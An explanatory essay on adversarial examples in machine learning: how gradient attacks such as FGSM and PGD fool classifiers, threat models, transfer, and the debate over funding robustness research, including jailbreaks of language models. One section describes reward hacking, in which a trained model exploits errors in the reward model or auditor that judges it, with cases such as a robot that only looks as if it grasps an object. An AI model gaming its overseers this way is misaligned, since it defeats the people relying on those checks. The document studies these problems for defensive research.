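# Adversarial examples as evidence of model brittleness and the case for robustness research

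## How a small change to an input can flip a neural network's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then labels it as something else, such as an ostrich. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the topic by 2020, according to a count cited in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Some researchers and funders read adversarial examples as evidence that neural networks are brittle and that work on making them robust deserves more money. Others accept the finding but would spend the money elsewhere. Much of their disagreement is about what the attacks do.

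### Turning the gradient on the input

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image, the input is a row of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using adjustable numbers called weights, and ends with a score for each label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer.

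Training sets the network's weights using images with known labels. A loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how bad the network's output is for image x when the true label is y and the weights are θ. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the right label high confidence, and large when it gives a wrong label high confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone rose a little. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

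An attacker uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss would change if each *pixel value* rose a little. This is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which the algorithm that trains the network can also compute efficiently. The attacker then adjusts the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

### From spam filters to deep networks

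The first targets were spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to an email could defeat a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The spammer misspelled the most incriminating words or added words typical of legitimate mail, and the message stayed readable. Many researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and it worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files.

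*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that altered malicious PDF files to evade a detector. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score while keeping the altered file within a set distance of the original. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack was at first less effective against neural networks because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave no useful direction. Once the attack also favoured files resembling legitimate ones, it evaded the neural networks too.

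Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected such a change to visibly alter the background or the shape of the object. Instead, for every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The ostrich pictures come from this paper. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich", though their average distortion was under two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow, a co-author, coined. His *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the two discoveries as concurrent,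 with the Biggio group's published first.

### How large a change counts as small

Goodfellow now prefers a wider definition of adversarial examples, covering any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Most research keeps to small changes because an image's original label still holds if the change is small enough. Testers need the right label to score a model, and asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive.

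Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm.

Researchers throughout the field use the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small colour images in 10 classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Croce and colleagues use the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget lets every value change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Their ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing all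 3,072 values by 8/255 would exceed that budget, with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, but an ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels a great deal.

These figures are conventions, and people dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all images that the standard attacks alter that much.

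### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to let a 3% change flip a network's answer, provided the input has many dimensions. Early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Take a score that multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each input then contributes a drop of only 0.0003 or so. All the drops point the same way, however, and the score falls by

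3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the answer depends on whether the score is above zero, an image that scored a comfortable 0.9 has changed class. Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. Every input still moves by exactly 8/255, but the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

An aimed change shifts the model's output about 55 times as much as a typical random one. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, the ratio is about 388. The effect of random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

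A deep network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, though, that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and proposed that a straight-line approximation of the loss would be good enough to attack. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x once and keeps only the sign of each entry, which shows whether raising that pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Multiplying the signs by ε, the most any pixel value may change, and adding the result to x gives the altered image x′. For a linear model separating two classes, no other change within this limit raises the loss more. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images altered with ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but people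 read the altered digits without difficulty. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of images altered this way and assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

The method works, but it is not settled why. The linear explanation competes with several others, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

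### Projected gradient descent

A single step assumes that the gradient at the original image stays accurate all the way to the edge of the budget. Where the loss curves, it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Biggio and colleagues had already used a projection of this kind on PDF files. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method standard for deep networks. Their attack started from a random point within ε of the original image and, in training on CIFAR-10, took seven steps of two brightness levels each, with ε set to eight levels. Seven steps could cover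 fourteen levels, so the attack had room to reach the limit and change direction along it.

A search that raises the loss step by step can get stuck at a low peak. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but these had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence covers only the networks they tried, and there may be rare, higher peaks that no run found.

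Multi-step attacks were more effective than a one-step attack against a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

### Threat models, robust accuracy and brittleness

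A percentage of this kind means little until the tester specifies the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Image research usually defines capabilities by a norm and a budget. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker does not know the weights and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows the defence, following the long-standing rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A defence that withstands white-box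 attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would account for every possible change within the budget, but computing that exactly is infeasible for sizable networks. Testers instead run strong attacks, such as the standard bundle AutoAttack, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

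The public leaderboard RobustBench includes a standard model trained with no defence. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 is 0.0%. Researchers use "brittleness" to mean this combination of high accuracy on ordinary inputs and failure under small changes that should not matter.

Brittleness differs from ordinary error. The same model mislabels about 5% of unaltered images, a rate that a tester can estimate by drawing images at random and counting mistakes. On images with common corruptions, the sort of damage that can occur naturally, RobustBench lists the model's accuracy as 73.46%, which is a clear loss but not a collapse. Both figures are averages, whereas brittleness concerns the worst case, which random sampling can miss entirely. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials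 would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a single failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it at once.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on a small network that read handwritten digits with 2% error. The adversarial changes raised the error to 100%, while random noise of about the same size raised it to 2.2%.

### Examples that fool other models

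An attacker who cannot see a model may still be able to fool it, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made against one network also fool another trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits in half and trained networks on each half. Examples made against one network caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, where random noise caused between 2% and 3%. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the errors rose to 98% and 43%. Transfer was therefore weak at the smallest effective size of change, and it depended heavily on how much the attacker could change the image.

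Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees were all considerably vulnerable to examples made against other types of model, while deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resilient. An attacker who can't see inside a model can therefore train a substitute, attack it with full knowledge, and send the resulting examples to the real target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 PDF files, labelled by the target, and got past the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it.

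Attacking several substitute models at once works even better. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images made to fool four ImageNet networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which wasn't used to make them, to between 0% and 6%. The changes to the images averaged about 17 brightness levels, far above today's usual limit of four. Making the target model give a particular wrong label is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that the same group found targeted examples rarely produce their intended label on another model.

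Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear explanation to account for transfer. They argued that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one model tends to cause errors in others. In their test on digits, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the deep network, the two models gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

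## The case for reading adversarial examples as a warning and funding robustness research

People want more robustness research for different reasons, and each reason depends on different facts. Carlini and colleagues list three: defending systems against real attackers, testing worst-case behaviour, and measuring progress towards human-level abilities. Researchers concerned with more powerful AI systems add that developers use some models to train or check others, and that a model in training can come to exploit errors in the model that judges it.

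### A counterexample to claims of safety

Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because its image classifier never makes a mistake that a person would find obvious. That claim covers every possible input, so a single photograph with an absurd label refutes it. Adversarial examples are an easy source of such photographs, and they refute the claim even if they are rare and nobody would ever attack the system.

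On this view, adversarial examples are an unsolved research problem, which is different from a realistic threat. Olsson (2019) drew that distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* and wrote that machine-learning experts usually know it but people in the media and policy often miss it. A research problem may rest on assumptions everyone knows are unrealistic, such as an attacker who can set every pixel separately, if those assumptions make the problem simple enough to study. Small perturbations to inputs whose correct labels are already known are about as simple as a robustness problem gets. Someone who cannot build a reliable classifier under those conditions has little basis for promising one under harder ones.

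Carlini and colleagues reason similarly. They call the usual norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, and accept that a model that resists them may not resist anything else. But they think a model that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail in more realistic settings too. That follows easily if a realistic attacker can do at least everything the laboratory attacker can. It is less certain when the real attacker can't directly control the model's input values, which they note is often the case with malware and language.

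*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) describes an artificial problem that shows how a model can pass ordinary tests and still be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. The network's boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid. A correct boundary would lie entirely in the gap between the spheres, but along most of its axes this one lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, but random sampling had never hit them. Davis draws the same lesson for photographs, where designers may believe they have taught a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that overlaps with birds on nearly all natural pictures.

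A single adversarial example can refute the claim that a classifier never fails badly, and researchers have found many since 2013. These examples justify distrusting certain safety claims, which requires no funding. They justify funding research only if some important system depends on a classifier never failing badly, with no person or second mechanism to catch the failure, and if what researchers learn from small perturbations also applies to the failures that matter in that system.

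### What average accuracy hides

Carlini and colleagues also see robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that a model can improve on one without improving on the other. On many well-studied tasks, the gap in ordinary accuracy between people and machines is small or has closed. Under attack, the same models can drop to the level of random guessing, far below "even the most uninformed human". Carlini and colleagues infer that people and machines reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways.

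Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, restated this argument with a new measurement. For each class they considered the set of all images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed the threshold. Then they estimated how many dimensions the samples filled, using the participation ratio:

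d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. d is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and equals the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10) if they vary equally in every direction. For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, d was about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently placed in that class, many of which look like noise to a person, it was about 3,060. Across 18 networks, those with lower d tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust remained far from the figure for photographs.

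The result is striking, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the human figure is probably too low. The photographs in a data set are only part of the human category, since a person would also confidently recognize a cat in a drawing or through a good deal of static. The paper's geometric explanation is that a set filling nearly all of image space must lie close to every image. In its simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set gains dimensions. The final distance is therefore about 7, still four times the longest change that the customary ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows. The model explains why the distance shrinks, but not why it becomes as small as it does.

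People are not a perfect standard either, since adversarial changes can fool them too, though the changes have to be much larger than those that fool a standard model. Carlini and colleagues mention that people who see an image only briefly appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples. In an experiment that Davis describes, Gaziv and colleagues adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and then attacked them with changes of up to 30 in ℓ2 distance. For comparison, two different ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The altered images also changed what human subjects reported seeing in exposures of up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

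The gap between people and machines is worth measuring for its own sake in the study of perception, but a funder who wants safer systems needs the gap to predict mistakes outside the test, and needs closing it to prevent some of those mistakes rather than only improve a test score. Salvatore and colleagues offer a looser justification, calling adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that if a decade of work has not aligned machine vision with human vision, aligning behaviour with human values over an even larger range of inputs may be harder still. This justification assumes that work on adversarial examples helps with alignment, which their measurements do not test.

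### People who gain from a model's errors

Some people profit when a deployed model is wrong. Carlini and colleagues give the examples of getting a malicious file past a detector, a sexual image past a filter, and an advertisement past an ad-blocker. They find researchers' favourite example, the altered road sign, less convincing because few attackers would make money by harming self-driving cars.

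Attackers have no reason to stay within a perturbation budget. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that malware does not have to resemble any particular harmless program as long as it evades the detector, and that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image or distort it in some new way. They support more robustness research but warn against concentrating on small-norm perturbations. They recommend also studying visible attacks, attacks the defender has not anticipated, and black-box attackers.

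One argument for funding robustness research is that machine-learning systems are easy to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that major operating systems almost certainly contain serious flaws but most attackers can't find one, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system is "often alarmingly easy". FAR.AI knew of no system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. *The Case for Robustness* (2024) adds that different language models are likely to share weaknesses because there are few internet-sized collections of text to train on, which is a reason to expect attacks on one model to work on others.

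The United States government now makes a version of this argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), control and adversarial robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs that programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and describes it in *AI Forge* (2026). According to the document, military systems have to work "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary", and attacks have moved beyond subtle changes to data. The challenges it lists include poisoned training data, AI attackers that probe a system thousands of times a second, groups of agents in which an enemy has subverted some members, and tests credible enough to support a decision to deploy. Small changes to photographs are not on the list, so funding for "adversarial robustness"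 in this sense may support quite different research from work to improve scores on CIFAR-10.

The existence of attackers does not show who should pay for defences. A company that loses money to evasion can buy its own, and FAR.AI conceded in 2023 that people were mostly not losing large sums to flaws in AI. But DARPA argues that national security problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they bring no immediate commercial payoff. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that competition tempts companies to cut corners on safety and that strict regulation usually comes only after a disaster.

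The security argument is the easiest to check against events. It holds only if attackers have a motive and fooling the model takes less money or effort than alternatives such as stealing a password or buying a new account. The research must also cover the changes those attackers would make to inputs before they move on to something else.

### When one model judges another

The safety argument applies even without a human attacker, as the training of modern language models shows. Developers want a model to give answers that people would rate highly, but people cannot rate every answer produced during training. They rate a sample, and the developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this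 procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The reward model is a learned function like any other, and it has errors. For an answer y, its score is

score(y) = r(y) + e(y)

where r(y) is the rating careful people would give and e(y) is the reward model's error. Training raises the sum. Early on, the cheapest way to a higher score may be a better answer, which raises r. As real improvements get harder to find, answers with a large positive e become the cheaper route, and nothing in the score separates the two.

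Suppose, for illustration, that the reward model badly overrates one answer in a million. A tester who checks 10,000 random answers will almost certainly miss the problem. A training process that tries 10 million different answers will find about ten of these overrated ones and, because they score so well, make answers like them more common. Good average accuracy therefore gives little protection. As Davis argues, a function that is right "virtually all of the time on natural inputs" isn't safe once it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones. This search has the same form as an attack on an image classifier, though, as FAR.AI notes, the adversary can be the training algorithm itself, which may be quite unsophisticated.

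There is some evidence that this happens. FAR.AI reports that reward models for language give high scores to gibberish, even when developers keep updating them during training. Developers therefore penalise the main model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which a trained agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. This example is weaker, because the game's own scoring rewarded that behaviour and no learned model misjudged it. People can easily spot gibberish, but an answer that fools both the reward model and the people who would correct it is more worrying. FAR.AI gives the example of a robot that learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

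FAR.AI subjectively rated how exposed different training and checking schemes are. It calls the model that developers will deploy the "main system" and the model that trains or checks it the "helper".

| Scheme | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they cannot easily check | Medium | High | High |
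| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that inspect or test the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Most of the differences come from how much incentive the main system has to exploit the helper's errors. When the helper's score is the training signal, training partly rewards the main system for finding those errors. Imitation only trains the main system to match a set of examples, which leaves little to exploit, but FAR.AI says it also limits the system to roughly human performance. A model that consults copies of itself does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail, though it is also well placed to find such questions. An auditing tool gives no training signal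 if developers use it only once, at the end, but FAR.AI doubts they will use it that way. A laboratory that has spent heavily on a model is likely to respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, and each attempt is another chance to pass the audit without fixing the fault.

Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness first among four unsolved problems of machine-learning safety, along with monitoring, alignment, and protecting the wider systems in which models operate. They link robustness to alignment because an optimiser will search for errors in any learned measure of human values. They therefore argue that learned reward functions should be adversarially robust and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes. They also argue for starting early, and cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its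 development. Hendrycks later explained that the paper only hinted at existential risk so that academic readers would not dismiss it.

In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author argue that studying images is useful even when the concern is reward models. Gradient attacks on images are the strongest available, they say, while attacks on text are weaker, so images give the best view of what defending against a powerful optimiser will require. They also list as a criticism that little knowledge has so far passed between the two fields. One reader of Davis's essay raised a deeper difficulty, which is that adversarial training relies on limiting changes to an input so that its original label stays correct. A powerful system searching for highly rated plans would be under no such limit, and nobody would have the right labels for the plans it found.

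Davis also recounts a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them, and he did not expect anyone to remove them in time. He would still have given Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. Davis, writing in 2024, took the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a hint that Christiano might prove right.

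The safety argument therefore holds only if developers keep relying on learned judges and the judges' errors are both harmful and hard for people to notice. Robustness must also be achievable against changes far less restricted than a few brightness levels, and unlikely to arrive in time without special effort. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance to a solution arriving before AI transforms the economy, 45% to one arriving afterward, and 35% to none ever arriving. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Those guesses make the problem look serious, but they also lower the expected return on trying to solve it. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about training methods that tolerate a fallible judge.

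## The case for spending the effort elsewhere

Nearly everyone who would spend the money elsewhere accepts that adversarial examples are real. They object mainly to the problems researchers chose and to how little the work has yielded. Some of these critics built the field. Goodfellow, who gave adversarial examples their name, co-wrote an early critique of defence research, and Carlini, who has broken many published defences, co-wrote a harsher one in 2026.

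### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all of them assumed the same attacker, who receives a random test image and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers outside a laboratory would keep to these restrictions, and sorted attackers by what they are free to do.

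| Type of attack | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input in ways no person can detect | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that a person would take for a real input | Getting past face-recognition cameras in a disguise that guards don't notice |
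| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries the required content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Subtlety often helps an attacker, since a subtle attack may run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't be subtle can usually use a more obvious method. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, and their viewers put up with it. The norms commonly used to measure changes to an image are also a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under these norms.

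The altered stop sign is a weak example of a threat on this analysis, because someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers already have to plan for a missing sign.

An attacker can even succeed without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about eight tries on average, compared with about nineteen for RobustBench's standard model.

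Whether a defence is worth its cost in clean accuracy therefore depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget. A defence that loses c points of clean accuracy and gains r points of robust accuracy raises overall accuracy only if

q > c / (c + r).

For the two CIFAR-10 networks, c is about 7.5 and r about 46, so attackers would have to supply about 14% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. A spam filter may well face that proportion of attacks, but software that sorts holiday photographs does not. The formula weights all errors equally, so the threshold would be lower where successful attacks do unusual harm.

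Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in the paper. He wrote that for security, the number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. His fast gradient sign method can alter most images in one step so that a model misclassifies them, which is far more convenient for an attacker than waiting for an ordinary mistake.

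Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether resistance to small changes carried over to larger ones. They took Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit on the size of changes, and changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked. A person could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to fool the network, and the attack used no knowledge of the network.

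They advise researchers motivated by security to begin with a real system and the people who attack it. The best defence may lie outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, for instance, and a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its appearance.

### Is a necessary condition the right place to start?

Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow again a co-author, gave the usual reply in 2019. They argued that because a less restricted attacker can also make small changes, resisting them is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient.

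Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that methods developed for small changes can be extended to other kinds of change. Rotating a photograph changes most of its pixel values a great deal, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation, and researchers can limit the angle just as they limit changes to pixels. They also point out that nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but then an attacker might fool both networks at once. An ℓp norm, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2, is a crude measure of similarity, but it is exact enough to support a mathematical guarantee.

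The logic is sound, but it only applies if an attacker can find the small change. A social media company might ban an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture, and someone who gets one attempt and can't see the model may never find a change that works.

The budget also has to be small enough that no change within it alters the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the example of ImageNet photographs that contain small objects. One change can hide the object while another of the same ℓ2 length is invisible, so a model that ignored every change of that length would mislabel the photograph with the hidden object. The 2020 paper also cites a finding that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the customary budget, can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

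Resistance to small perturbations is only one of many necessary conditions for security. A secure model must also withstand random shifts, stray lines and other clumsy changes. Gilmer and colleagues would start with those, because unskilled attackers already use them and testers can measure the results more reliably. They note that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions trained models on the same kind of attack used to test them, and did not seem to help against other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which such training did improve resistance to other changes. How often that happens matters more to a funder than whether resistance to small perturbations is necessary.

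### Language models and the loss of a clear target

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that a decade of research has largely failed to solve even the problem of small image perturbations. They think the field's newer problems with large language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they fear another decade of work without meaningful progress.

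Researchers agreed that an attack on an image classifier succeeded if the change to the image stayed within a set limit and the classifier gave the wrong label. Success is harder to define for a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce harmful material despite its safeguards, because "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no obvious limit on what the attacker can change. A classifier only has to keep answering "cat" while the altered picture still shows a cat, but developers want a language model to withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user types. In some research the attacker may even retrain the model.

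Strong attacks on language models are also harder to generate automatically. An attacker can change pixel values slightly in the direction a gradient indicates, but text consists of separate words and symbols, so gradients are a much weaker guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. This makes it harder to defend models with adversarial training, which needs a program that can produce many strong attacks.

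Judging the results is difficult too. Researchers often use a second language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, but it is less reliable than a person and an attacker may be able to fool it. If a defence contains a filter much like the judge, it can let harmful answers through and still earn a near-perfect score, because the judge misses the same answers as the filter. A model that refuses every request would also look safe, so testers have to measure how useful each model is across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

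Rando and colleagues trace the same change in six research areas, including unlearning. Unlearning originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular record, a precise goal with exact solutions. Researchers now also want to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the model's knowledge of biology, but nobody can say exactly which knowledge is dangerous.

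The paper considers several opposing views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that the new difficulties are a normal part of real security. Another is that stopping jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

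Companies increasingly add filters and other safeguards around their models, which may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but complain that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complicated and secret. They also concede that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but argue that the worst case has barely improved. Most of the work they cite on this dates from 2024 or earlier.

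Rando and colleagues recommend changing how people do this research, though a funder could take all this as a reason to stop paying for it. They think researchers should either demonstrate real vulnerabilities that cause clear, immediate harm, or study narrow problems defined as precisely as small perturbations. They argue that if the field can't solve those narrow problems, it has "little hope" with vaguer ones. Their findings complicate the 2018 critique, in which Gilmer and colleagues wanted security researchers to leave the toy problem for more realistic ones. Rando and colleagues found that when the field did so, it became harder to tell whether anything was improving. A good security research programme would need both realistic attackers and a precise measure of success, which are hard to combine in work on language models.

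### Building around parts that fail

Funders often ask how neglected a problem is (how few people already work on it) and how tractable it is (how much progress extra work would bring). In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI judged robustness to be not very neglected and its tractability to be low to medium. It preferred what it called fault-tolerant alignment, which means training and checking AI systems in ways that still work when some of the models involved are exploitable.

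FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. Its bar for a solution was low, since it would have counted the problem as solved even if attackers would permanently be able to trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade.

Solving adversarial robustness early would take either an unexpected insight or steady progress alongside broader improvements in AI. FAR.AI thought a later solution more likely, because much of the world economy would then depend on vulnerable systems, and defending them could attract as much money as all information security does today. AI could also do some of the research. Cryptography offers a precedent. Researchers broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard in 1999, but the standard that the United States adopted in 2001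 is still secure in practice. However, better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, and human intelligence does not stop cults from manipulating people.

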